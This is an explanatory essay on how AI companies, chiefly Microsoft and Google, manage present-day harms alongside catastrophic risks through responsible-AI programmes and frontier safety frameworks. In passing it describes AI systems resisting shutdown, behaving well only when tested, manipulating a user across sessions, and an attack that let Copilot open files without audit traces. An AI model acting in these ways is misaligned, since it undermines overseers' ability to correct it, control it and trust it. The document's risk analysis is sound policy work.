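# How companies manage present-day AI harms alongside catastrophic risks

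## How companies came to run two kinds of AI risk programme

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) tend to manage its risks through two sets of rules. A general responsible-AI programme covers every AI system the company builds or uses. It consists of principles, internal requirements and reviews meant to keep those systems from harming people or breaking the law. A frontier safety framework covers only the company's most capable models. It is a published policy for testing them for catastrophic risks and responding to the results. "Frontier model" here means a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. "Catastrophic risk" means a risk of mass death or comparably large damage, though the exact threshold varies by law and company.

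Responsible-AI programmes grew out of concern about near-term harms, which existing systems already cause or could soon cause, such as discrimination or loss of privacy. Frontier safety frameworks grew out of concern about long-term risks, which are possible harms expected mainly from more capable future systems. The labels "near-term" and "long-term" are in common use, although they conflate how soon a harm comes with how severe it is. Google and Microsoft, among others, now run both kinds of programme.

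### What each programme does

Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard is a fairly typical example of the general kind of programme. As Microsoft (2022) describes it, the second version breaks broad principles, such as accountability, into goals that a product team can act on, including impact assessment, data governance and human oversight. Each goal has requirements that apply throughout the system's life, and the Standard identifies tools for meeting them. The team writes the impact assessment in the first stages of design, recording who has a stake in the system, what good it should do and what harm it might do. Uses that Microsoft classes as sensitive get a further review.

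Microsoft cites speech recognition as a case of bias. In March 2020 an academic study found that speech-to-text products across the technology industry had error rates nearly twice as high for members of some Black and African American communities as for white users. Microsoft reviewed its work and concluded that its testing before release had not taken enough account of how differently people speak. It brought in a sociolinguist and set out to collect more varied speech data, which meant working out how to gather recordings from a community respectfully. The harm was that a whole group of people got a worse product, even though no single garbled transcript was a disaster, and it took outside researchers to measure it.

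In the same announcement, Microsoft said it would retire the feature of Azure Face, its face-analysis service, that infers a person's emotional state from their face. Privacy was one of several reasons. Experts had also pointed out that scientists do not agree on what an emotion is, and that such inferences may not carry over from one region or group of people to another. Microsoft cited a general privacy concern rather than a particular breach, so the decision was preventive, whereas the speech-recognition work fixed an existing problem. Both are forms of mitigation, which means any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe.

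A frontier safety framework covers harms that a company must prevent because repair would come too late. One example, from the 2025 survey *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*, is that a capable model could let people with little skill build chemical weapons that only well-resourced states could build before. The survey was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The developer tests whether its model could give such people real help. If it could, the model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer must strengthen the safeguards or hold the model back. The developer then adds mitigations and judges whether they make it safe to release the model or train it further. This "if-then" rule lets a company commit in advance to a response to abilities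 that no model yet has.

Many of these developers already had broad risk policies, and the Forum argues for a second layer to cover risks with four features. The model must add to the danger beyond what existing tools, such as search engines, already offer. The possible damage must be severe and widespread, there must be a credible path to it, even if an unlikely one, and it must be able to happen all at once or be impossible to undo. Biased transcription lacks the last feature, since Microsoft could learn of the gap and start to narrow it, whereas a chemical attack can't be undone. This seems a reasonable ground for separate treatment, but it is the companies' own account of their practice. The Forum also concedes that developers have only limited evidence about how extreme harms would come about, so choosing which risks get the extra layer takes a good deal of judgement.

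### From principles to frameworks

The general programmes came first. In 2017 Microsoft set up the Aether Committee, a group of researchers, engineers and policy experts, which helped write the principles the company adopted in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Google published its own principles in June 2018, under pressure from employees. Digital Trends reported that more than 4,000 of them had signed a letter asking the company to stop work on Project Maven, a military project for analysing drone footage. Google's seven principles included avoiding unfair bias and building privacy into design, and the company also listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons. Neither company's list singled out mass-casualty misuse of a general-purpose model.

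Principles this broad give engineers little guidance on what to do. Microsoft created an Office of Responsible AI to coordinate the work across the company, and it launched the first version of its Standard internally in the autumn of 2019. A public version came out in 2022, and requirements for generative AI, which produces text or images, followed in 2023.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale dangers from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had once led Google's ethical AI team together, published a response with the linguist Emily Bender and the researcher Angelina McMillan-Major. They objected that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored harms that AI companies were already causing. In May the Center for AI Safety,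 another non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, and critics again replied that talk of extinction distracted from existing harms. This dispute was mostly about public attention. Whether concern about extinction also draws staff and budgets away from existing harms inside companies is a separate question, and evidence on it is harder to find.

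The first frontier safety frameworks appeared in late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote an introduction to the idea at around the same time. In a paper, the UK government described much the same approach, which it called "responsible capability scaling". A developer assesses risks, sets thresholds in advance, commits to specific mitigations at each threshold, and is prepared to pause if those mitigations are missing. The government presented this as a way to manage the risks of both current systems and more dangerous future ones, but the frameworks that companies have published mostly cover severe risks.

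What turned a practice of a few companies into something like an industry norm was a promise to governments. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary agreement with 16 companies and other organisations from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia. Each signatory undertook to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy, the signatories also promised to:

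- assess the risks of their frontier models before release and, as appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how they chose them;
- refrain from developing or deploying a model at all, in the extreme case, if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold;
- assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to the work, and report publicly on how they carry it out.

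The agreement applies only to frontier models. It touches on some wider matters, such as helping users recognise AI-generated images and sound, but a signatory could keep all its promises about thresholds without mentioning biased transcription.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released detailed policies before the other signatories. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), published that August, compared the three and found that all of them covered the risks of biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that act or carry out AI research on their own. Other companies followed as the deadline approached. Microsoft first published its Frontier Governance Framework in February 2025, more than five years after the first version of its Standard. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute counted 20 organisations that had agreed to the Commitments, but observed that speakers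 at the French summit that month stressed the benefits of AI over its risks, which left the future of the Commitments in some doubt. Even so, the Frontier Model Forum counted more than a dozen frameworks by June 2025. That December, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve of them, noted that lawmakers had begun to use the frameworks as a source and point of reference.

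### The four functions in NIST's framework

In January 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body, released a public AI risk management framework that does not separate the two kinds of risk. It is voluntary and applies to any organisation in any sector. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, and includes risks that are long-term or short-term, local or systemic. It therefore covers both frequent small harms and rare enormous ones.

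NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) describes the framework's four functions. *Govern* means deciding who is responsible, which rules apply and how much risk the organisation will accept, and it is part of the other three functions. *Map* means establishing what a system is for, who will use it and whom it might affect, in enough detail for an initial decision on whether to go ahead. *Measure* means testing and tracking the risks found through mapping, including those to fairness and privacy, and recording any that nobody can yet measure. *Manage* means allocating resources to those risks in order of priority, choosing whether to reduce, avoid, transfer or accept each one, and preparing for incidents. NIST does not prescribe a fixed order and expects organisations to repeat the functions.

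In the speech-recognition case, a team would map whose voices the product will process, measure the error rate for each group of speakers, and manage any gap by deciding whether it justifies a delay, more data or a warning to customers. For chemical weapons, a team would map the steps a novice cannot complete alone, measure how much the model helps with them, and manage the risk by deciding how strong the safeguards have to be. The two processes share these three stages but differ in almost everything else, including the expertise of the people who do the work.

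The two companies with the longest-running programmes organise their reports around these functions. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) follows the four in order, and under "govern" it lists the Frontier Safety Framework alongside policies on child safety and self-harm and a framework for security and privacy. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) uses the same four and adds a central review before release. The shared structure makes the reports easier to compare, but the programmes can accept different levels of risk because NIST leaves each organisation to set its own.

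NIST is firmer about when to stop. It advises organisations to halt development and deployment safely when significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are occurring, or catastrophic risks are present. Severe present harm is thus as good a reason to stop as the prospect of catastrophe. NIST also warns against wasting scarce resources on trying to remove all risk, and tells organisations to deal with the highest risks most urgently. It does not say how to rank a harm that is certainly happening against a disaster that may never happen. The agency is now revising the framework.

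### One company, two programmes

People often describe these arrangements as "tiered". A tier is a class of risks, models or uses that receives its own level of testing, review and safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum uses the word in this loose sense when it explains why companies stratify risks by severity and scale, but the word does not refer to a single agreed standard. The Forum acknowledges that developers share no numerical definition of a severe risk, and companies structure their programmes differently. Google keeps its frontier framework alongside its other policies. Microsoft also has a separate framework, but it has rebuilt its Standard so that every system meets core requirements and certain cases, such as frontier models and emotionally sensitive conversations with a chatbot, must meet extra ones.

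However a company arranges its two programmes, one organisation has to do the work of both. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft conducted nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features before release and supported more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses, while also extending its frontier framework to cover the loss of human control over AI systems. The work requires different kinds of expertise, so a sociolinguist cannot replace a chemist. Senior people with decision authority, the power to approve, delay or stop the training or release of a system, have limited time for either subject. In Seoul, the signatories promised sufficient resources for the severe risks of frontier models, but did not specify what would remain for other work. Work on one kind of risk may take staff, money or attention from the other, which economists call crowding out, or the same people and tests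 may serve both. How, then, can a company with limited staff, time and attention answer for both the harms its systems cause now and the catastrophes that later ones might cause?

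## What makes a harm near-term or long-term

A company that divides its staff between present harms and future catastrophes must first decide which harms belong in each group. The usual labels, "near-term" and "long-term", are not much help. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) examined how researchers who study AI's effects on society used these terms, and found that even a single writer could switch between kinds of meaning. One of its examples is Miles Brundage's 2017 guide to careers in AI policy, which defines near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only, or much more, once AI is far more advanced. AI help with cyberattacks fits both definitions, while the effect of today's data collection on what people expect of privacy may fit neither if it takes decades to show.

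### Four dimensions behind two labels

Prunkl and Whittlestone first list five things that the labels run together: when an issue arises, what kind of technology it involves, how well people understand it, how high the stakes are and for how many people, and how long the consequences last. They then reduce these to four dimensions:

- *Capabilities*: whether the concern is with current AI systems or with much more advanced ones.
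- *Impacts*: whether it is with AI's immediate effects on society or with effects much further into the future.
- *Certainty*: whether those effects are fairly certain and well understood, or more speculative.
- *Extremity*: whether effects of every size matter, or mainly those that may be very large.

The shorter list has no separate entry for how long a harm lasts. Duration seems to belong under impacts, because one of the neglected questions raised there is whether injustices from today's algorithms could have irreversible consequences for inequality. All four dimensions are matters of degree. They also overlap somewhat, since anyone who looks for very large effects will probably have to accept some speculation.

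The "term" in "near-term" and "long-term" might refer to AI's capabilities or to its impacts. Certainty and extremity are closer to reasons for choosing one problem over another. The computer scientist Andrew Ng appealed to certainty when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody has yet set foot. The Open Philanthropy Project, a funder, appealed to extremity when it preferred to work on developments that would affect more people more deeply. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that the tension between these two motives is a major reason the two research communities remain separate.

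People who argue about when AI harms will arrive can miss what they disagree about. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon, and concluded that it was no threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Etzioni's main target, had never assumed it would come soon. The dispute was actually over how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces the division to differences other than timing. The two sides disagree about how likely people are to build AI agents they cannot control. They also tend to differ in values, with one side trying to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, and the other attending first to those who already carry most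 of the burdens.

Prunkl and Whittlestone plot AI's capabilities against its impacts and find a neglected area, where both of them do most of their work: the long-term effects of AI that is not much more advanced than today's. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) identifies five areas in which AI could bring lasting change, for better or worse: science, cooperation, power, values, and how people come to know things. Anyone who takes "long-term" to mean only superintelligence will overlook most of them.

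### Five cases

The five kinds of harm in the table show how much the classification of a harm as near-term or long-term depends on the dimension considered. Prunkl and Whittlestone did not classify these cases, so each entry is a judgement about a typical instance, and some are open to dispute.

| Case | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | Current AI | Immediate rejection, but lost pay and experience can last a career | High: testers can compare groups of applicants | Moderate for each person, large if many employers use one tool |
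| Leak of private chats | Current AI | Immediate, and nobody can recall the text | High | Usually limited, severe for some people |
| Chatbot linked to a user's suicide | Current AI | Immediate and permanent | Mixed: the chatbot's part in the death may be hard to establish | Total for one person, small in numbers |
| AI-assisted cyberattack on infrastructure | Current AI can help, more advanced AI could do more alone | Immediate once the attack comes | Mixed: the help is real, the scale of damage uncertain | Potentially very large |
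| Loss of control over an autonomous system | Current AI for small lapses, much more advanced AI for a system nobody can stop | Immediate for small lapses, later and perhaps permanent at worst | High for small lapses, speculative at worst | From trivial to human extinction |

The leak sits comfortably under "near-term", and the worst form of lost control under "long-term". The other cases fit less well.

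Cyberattacks are the clearest example of a harm that doesn't fit the division between near-term and long-term. Frontier safety frameworks group them with dangers that people usually call long-term, but an attacker can get help from a model that is already on sale. A manager who postponed work on cyberattacks because of the "long-term" label would be confusing how severe a harm is with how soon it could happen.

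In the suicide case, the label "near-term" can mislead in the opposite direction. It fits the capabilities and timing, but it is badly wrong if it also suggests a mild or repairable harm. The case is also hard to classify on the four dimensions. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe extremity mainly in terms of scale, so the term covers both how badly a harm affects a person and how many people it affects. Irreversibility doesn't settle the classification either. The Frontier Model Forum uses it to help identify the risks that need a frontier framework, but a death is irreversible without being widespread.

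The hiring tool is a current system whose effects may last a very long time. An applicant who misses a first job may earn less for decades, and if the employer trains its next tool on data about the staff it has hired, the bias can persist after the original tool is retired. Loss of control covers a range of cases. An agent that deletes the wrong files and a system that resists every attempt to shut it down differ on all four dimensions. Bristow and colleagues call the label "long-term" inaccurate because failures of control may do significant harm within a decade, if they have not done so already.

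### The medium term

Some researchers have responded to problems with the near-term and long-term categories by adding a third. Parson, Re, Solow-Niederman and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*, drew attention to the region between today's problems and superintelligence, where AI might transform societies while remaining mostly under human control. Baum (2020) developed the idea in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, which defines near-term AI as AI that already exists or has a clear path to being built and deployed, long-term AI as AI with at least human-level general intelligence, and medium-term AI as anything in between.

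Baum lists six dimensions that could define near-term and long-term AI (chronology, feasibility, certainty, capability, impacts and urgency), but uses feasibility to define near-term AI and capability to define long-term AI. Prunkl and Whittlestone found much the same switch in Brundage, although Baum makes it openly and points out the odd results. Under these definitions, a bomber fitted with today's targeting software might still be flying in the 2050s and running near-term AI, while long-term AI could arrive within 25 years.

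Baum introduced the new category partly to bring together "presentists", who favour attention to existing AI, and "futurists", who favour attention to radically more capable AI. Baum proposes that there is an intermediate period both should care about. Autonomous weapons are an example. Presentists worry about whether such weapons can tell soldiers from civilians, which will still matter as the technology improves, and futurists worry that an arms race could shape how more advanced AI gets built. The alternative is that the intermediate period is a "dead zone", too hard to foresee to interest presentists and not radical enough to interest futurists. Which is right depends on how much carries over from one period to the next. Baum found some support for common ground but could not settle the question in every area.

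Institutions provide the strongest evidence of continuity. The permanent members of the United Nations Security Council still reflect the outcome of the Second World War because nobody can assemble the consensus needed to change them. The comparison with companies is imperfect, but a review process that a company designs for hiring tools could plausibly still be in place when it has far more capable systems to review.

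The boundaries also move. Baum defined all three periods from the standpoint of 2019 and 2020, when a chatbot that could advise on almost anything and remember earlier conversations was arguably medium-term AI. Such chatbots are now everyday products, so a company that sorts harms by period will have to keep re-sorting them. Adding a middle period also does little to help classify the cyberattack or the suicide, which are hard to place because their timing and severity don't match.

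### Catastrophe by accumulation

The cases so far have separated present harms from catastrophes, though not neatly. Some researchers argue that present harms could turn into catastrophes. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) adopts Baum's definitions and examines how AI that exists or will soon exist might add to existential risk. Existential risk is a higher bar than catastrophic risk, because it means human extinction or a decline from which humanity could never recover.

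The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts two ways in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event. The standard example is a superintelligent system with the goal of making paperclips, which seizes the world's resources to make more of them and removes anyone who might switch it off. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which individually minor emissions add up to a significant total.

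Kasirzadeh's main illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040, called the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for Manipulation, Insecurity, Surveillance and erosion of Trust, Economic destabilisation and Rights infringement. She attaches no probability to any part of it. In this scenario, fabricated media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information cannot cooperate on a recovery, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

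### Could bias or manipulation accumulate that far?

For an ordinary present-day harm to end in catastrophe by this route, several things would have to be true at once. Kasirzadeh's account implies roughly the following conditions:

1. The harm persists, or recurs faster than people repair it.
2. It spreads from the area where it begins into others, such as from the job market into politics.
3. It interacts with other harms so that together they do more damage than they would separately.
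4. Society becomes less able to correct itself as the damage builds up.
5. A shock arrives while society is in this weakened state, and the collapse that follows is beyond recovery.

Bias could meet the early conditions. If many employers bought the same hiring tool, the same applicants would fail everywhere, and over time their loss of income might lead to a loss of faith in institutions. It is much harder to see why society would become less able to respond, because bias shows up in statistics and people who suffer discrimination can sue, organise and vote. In the speech-recognition case, outside researchers found the gap and Microsoft set out to narrow it. Many societies have also lived with severe discrimination for centuries without collapsing. That doesn't excuse discrimination, but it does count against the idea that bias alone leads to collapse.

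Manipulation is a better candidate because it can damage society's ability to correct problems. A public that cannot agree on what is happening will struggle to fix it, and in Kasirzadeh's scenario each successful manipulation leaves people more open to the next. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes how this might begin with a single user, who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who checked the replies one at a time would find nothing wrong. Over many sessions, though, the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts and offers more of them, and the user finds alternatives harder to consider.

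The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Li and colleagues draw on research into social media, where positive feedback on expressions of moral outrage made users more likely to express outrage later. But the study measured what people posted and did not directly measure how angry they were. Among adolescents, the link between social media use and well-being was positive for some, negative for others and small or absent for the rest. Studies of AI companions have even found short-lived reductions in loneliness. Li and colleagues therefore treat accumulation through chatbots as something to investigate. They add that it would be hard to detect because there is no single striking event, isolation may lead to chatbot use rather than result from it, and averages can hide a group that is doing badly. The lack of proof is therefore less reassuring than it would be for a harm that was easy to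 measure.

Even in Kasirzadeh's scenario, a cyberattack causes the blackouts, rather than bias or manipulation, and frontier safety frameworks already cover cyberattacks. The scenario also includes AI-assisted biological weapons. The everyday harms make recovery harder, so it seems more accurate to call them risk factors than separate paths to catastrophe. Reducing manipulation might then lower catastrophic risk as well as protect people now, but nobody has shown by how much.

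Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing the COVID-19 pandemic as a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic shows how fast disruption can spread, but it is weaker evidence for a collapse beyond recovery, because economies and supply chains recovered. She also accepts that researchers still need ways to recognise when accumulating damage is nearing a dangerous threshold, and suggests computer simulations as a next step.

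Jedlička (2026) makes a different criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that Kasirzadeh counts only the feedback that makes things worse and leaves out the feedback that would slow the decline, so that society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He makes the same criticism of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025), which describes people slowly losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over their roles. The criticism matters because both accounts depend on society losing its ability to correct itself, which neither has tested. But Jedlička doesn't think resistance makes the future safe. He expects serious social conflict over AI, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive, and that conflict could itself be disruptive.

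If accumulation is a real danger, testing one model before release is a poor way to detect it, because the damage depends on months of use and on what other companies' systems do. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they see, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system. The proposal also includes central oversight of the most advanced AI.

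### Who gets to say "safety"

Some researchers and organisations use the word "safety" only or mainly for catastrophic risks from future AI. Bristow and colleagues object that using it exclusively for human extinction implies that discrimination by AI, in law enforcement for example, is not a safety matter for the people it hurts. Someone whom the police wrongly arrest because of a faulty face match may well be in physical danger. Bristow and colleagues also object to "near-term", which can make people who work on discrimination sound short-sighted even though discrimination will continue for the foreseeable future.

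*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends a broad definition, on which research counts as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that where the boundary is drawn influences who works with whom, how researchers set priorities and whom policymakers consult as experts. If "safety" covers only catastrophe, for example, policymakers may never consult a specialist in discrimination. But even the broad definition mostly excludes questions about who may legitimately hold power over AI and what justice requires for people an AI system has already harmed, so critics who get it adopted may still find some of their concerns left out.

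A narrow term mainly helps keep technical work focused on its intended problems. Suppose a researcher is building a method to detect whether an AI system behaves well only because it knows it is being tested. This would be a strange contribution to self-driving cars, because cars crash through lack of skill and engineers can check most of what matters on real roads. A reviewer who took "safety" to mean fewer crashes would probably reject the project, and a researcher anxious to please that reviewer would gradually shift to a different problem.

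Paul Christiano, who works on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), also feared that companies would use alignment methods to make their products "extremely conservative and inoffensive", and that frustrated users would then turn against alignment itself. Stephen Casper, who quotes the passage in a reply, accepts this worry but disputes that work on existential safety is separate from near-term applications.

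The defence of a narrow term is a good argument for giving research projects precise names, but a weaker one for reserving the word "safety" for one group of them. A team that studies how systems deceive their testers can simply say so. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would still object, as they oppose a separate discipline for existential risk under any name. Companies will probably need some separation anyway, because the expertise differs so much. This becomes a problem if a warning about discrimination carries less weight in a product release decision because the team that raised it does not have "safety" in its title.

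## How risks are sorted into tiers

Companies can't send every product to every reviewer, so they have to decide which rules apply to which system. They sort systems by purpose, by what the underlying model can do, and by the layer of technology a team is building. They may also consider how soon a harm might occur, but this is a poor guide and they seldom rely on it alone. Each of these criteria leaves some harms unreviewed.

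### Four sorting rules

Companies that sort by use start with the decision or activity that a system affects. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary disclosure, describes three classes of use. Restricted uses are subject to specific limits that the company's Office of Responsible AI sets and updates. Sensitive uses could significantly affect someone's life opportunities, physical safety or human rights, and teams must report them to the same office. Unsupported uses are foreseeable ones that Microsoft did not design or test the system for, or that it advises customers to avoid.

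Under this rule, a crude model that ranks job applicants gets more scrutiny than a more capable one that suggests crossword clues, which seems right. The weakness is that somebody has to anticipate each use. A general-purpose chatbot has thousands of uses, and the worst of them, such as planning a nerve-agent attack, won't appear in any product plan. The rule can also miss small harms that add up over many ordinary uses.

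Sorting by capability means rating a model by what it could do in anyone's hands, whatever product is planned for it. This catches the nerve agent, and can do so before release, while the developer still controls who has access. But the hiring tool passes because it can't do anything remarkable, and the speech-recognition products that made more errors with Black speakers would have passed easily too. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches none of the capability thresholds poses an acceptable risk for further development and release. That judgment covers only the serious risks the framework lists, and Google leaves other harms to its wider practices.

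Time horizon limits which risks the other rules apply to. Microsoft's frontier framework covers only capabilities that could emerge in the "short-to-medium term". A practical reason for such a limit is that engineers can only test for something they can describe fairly precisely. But companies can misjudge what is coming, and the list of covered risks changes quickly. Microsoft tracked three high-risk capabilities in April 2025 and five by February 2026, having added loss of control and harmful manipulation. New laws as well as new technology prompted that revision, so a risk's place on the list doesn't depend only on when it is expected to arrive.

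The remaining rule sorts risks by layer. A model is the trained system, a platform is a service developers build on, and an application is the product people use. Google explains in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that only some of the risks it has mapped are relevant to test at the model level. Its examples are self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself), offensive cybersecurity, child safety and persuasion. Tests of applications cover a wider range of safety, privacy and security problems.

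Microsoft's image generator MAI-Image-1 shows why layers of safeguards matter. When the team tested the model without safeguards, deliberately hostile prompts could produce some harmful images. The team added filters for prompts and images, then more detectors for borderline cases. A separate child-safety review found that an innocent request for "people jumping on a trampoline" might produce images of children even though the user hadn't asked for them. The team made the filter more sensitive and accepted that it would wrongly block some harmless images. The platform and the consumer application then added their own safeguards.

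Sorting risks by layer works less well for faults that arise between components. In one case Microsoft describes, outside researchers found that attackers could use its Copilot assistant to open files without leaving a trace in the main audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security logs, found no evidence of harm to customers, and fixed the fault. Someone testing only the language model would have had little reason to look for it. Such faults are more likely with agents, which are AI systems that use other software to carry out tasks in several steps. Microsoft doesn't assign agents to any one layer, because their abilities can come from all three.

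### Microsoft's general track

Microsoft uses all four rules. Its Responsible AI Standard first sorts technology into three layers (models, platform services and applications), each with core requirements that apply to everything in that layer. The first core requirement is to "know" the technology, which means working out which features or uses need extra assessment. Additional scenario requirements apply in particular cases, such as frontier models, agents and sensitive interactions.

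Microsoft's sensitive-interactions policy covers open-ended conversation in which the system remembers the user and adapts to them. It requires teams to limit humanlike behaviour and set boundaries that discourage emotional entanglement, with stronger protection for young people. Microsoft has therefore addressed emotional reliance, even though people dispute whether it belongs among ordinary product risks or graver ones. The rebuilt Standard also adds a chapter on how Microsoft deploys AI applications that other companies built.

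Microsoft does much of its sorting through a short questionnaire. An employee answers a few factual questions about a planned release, and Microsoft's tools determine which requirements apply. Product teams therefore don't need to be experts in every policy. But a wrong or understated answer can lead to requirements that are too light, so Microsoft has added quality checks.

The most demanding part of the general track is the Sensitive Uses review. Any one of three triggers is enough, and each covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use:

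- The system could have a consequential impact on someone's legal status or life opportunities, for example by deciding who gets priority for healthcare.
- It could cause significant physical or psychological injury. Microsoft's example is a system that gives safety alerts in an industrial workplace.
- It could restrict or undermine people's human rights, as cameras with computer vision in public spaces might restrict the right to assemble.

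The triggers don't set a minimum number of victims or depend on how capable the model is. A system that could keep one person from getting treatment qualifies, even though it would fall far below the thresholds in a frontier framework.

The sensitive-use team has handled over 1,900 submissions since 2019, nearly a quarter of them in the year to June 2026. More than 30 per cent of that year's cases involved agents or systems with similar autonomy. Nearly 30 per cent were systems that Microsoft built for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were in healthcare and life sciences. These figures indicate the team's workload, but not how often a review changed or stopped a product.

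In 2025 the Office of Responsible AI set up an Emerging Technologies programme to give teams early advice on new abilities that no rule covers yet, such as long-term memory and agents that operate a computer. The advice may later become a core or scenario requirement. This is sensible for risks that don't yet have a tier, though teams are presumably less bound by advice than by a requirement.

### Microsoft's frontier track

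Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, in its February 2026 version, deals with threats to national security and to public safety on a large scale. It tracks five capabilities:

- *Weapons*: giving significant help to someone who wants to develop and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- *Offensive cyberoperations*: giving similar help with highly disruptive or destructive cyberattacks.
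- *Advanced autonomy*: completing expert-level tasks alone, including AI research.
- *Loss of control*: undermining human control until nobody can reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- *Harmful manipulation*: strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs at scale.

The process runs as follows:

1. *Decide which models to test.* The framework covers models that fall under frontier rules in laws such as the European Union's AI Act and the California and New York statutes. It also covers existing models that Microsoft substantially retrains, which means using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If Microsoft doesn't know the original figure for another company's model, it assumes 10^25 operations, which puts the cut-off at about 3.3 × 10^24.
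2. *Look for leading indicators.* Testers measure general abilities that tend to come before the dangerous ones, including scientific reasoning, planning and advanced software engineering. They do this during the main phase of training, after it, after the later refinement, and before release. They repeat the tests at least every six months.
3. *Assess strong models more deeply.* Testers now look for the tracked capabilities themselves. They try to draw out the model's full ability, for instance by retraining it for the task or connecting it to useful tools. They also consider how much it adds to what people can already get elsewhere.
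4. *Score the model.* It receives low, medium, high or critical for each capability. Low and medium models can go ahead under the general programme's requirements.
5. *Add mitigations.* A high or critical score brings tighter security, so that nobody steals the model, and safeguards such as refusals, monitoring and release to trusted users first.
6. *Score it again.* The model must come down to low or medium.
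7. *Approve or pause.* Executives decide on release. If Microsoft cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk, it undertakes to pause development and deployment until it can.

Microsoft defines the levels in words rather than numbers, on the ground that the science is still too young for anything firmer. In shortened form, they are:

| Capability | Low | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Offers only public information | Gives some help to an expert with a known threat | Meaningfully helps an expert with a novel threat, or someone with a science education with a known one | Meaningfully helps an expert with a highly dangerous novel threat, or greatly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person |
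| Cyberattacks | Gathers public information | Partly automates target-finding and planning for simple attacks | Helps people of low to medium skill carry out highly disruptive attacks | Helps low-skilled people exploit major flaws, or experts defeat well-defended targets |
| Autonomy | Does a few basic tasks, such as coding that takes a person under an hour | Does coding worth a few hours of human work, but needs help with complex errors | Does general work worth several days, or most coding at expert level | Fully automates AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour |

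Microsoft's list of capabilities includes loss of control and harmful manipulation, but this table omits them because the company hasn't set levels for them. It is still researching how to test for both before release and how much risk to accept. A model may therefore raise concern about either, but the framework has no defined score that would start steps 5 to 7.

The leading-indicator stage relies on general benchmarks as an early warning, but a model with narrow training in, say, biology might be more dangerous than its general scores suggest. Microsoft partly accepts this, since it plans to move towards testing directly for dangerous capabilities as the methods mature. It also requires benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70 per cent, so it has to keep replacing tests as models improve.

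Microsoft leaves some harms out of the five capabilities in its frontier tier because they depend too much on where and how people use a model. It tells those who build on a model about these "residual risks, for example relating to bias or discrimination", and expects whoever builds the model into a product to do much of the further testing. Within the company, its broader programme covers these harms. The frontier tier also leaves out harms that are too uncertain: "Longer-term or more speculative capabilities are the subject of ongoing research".

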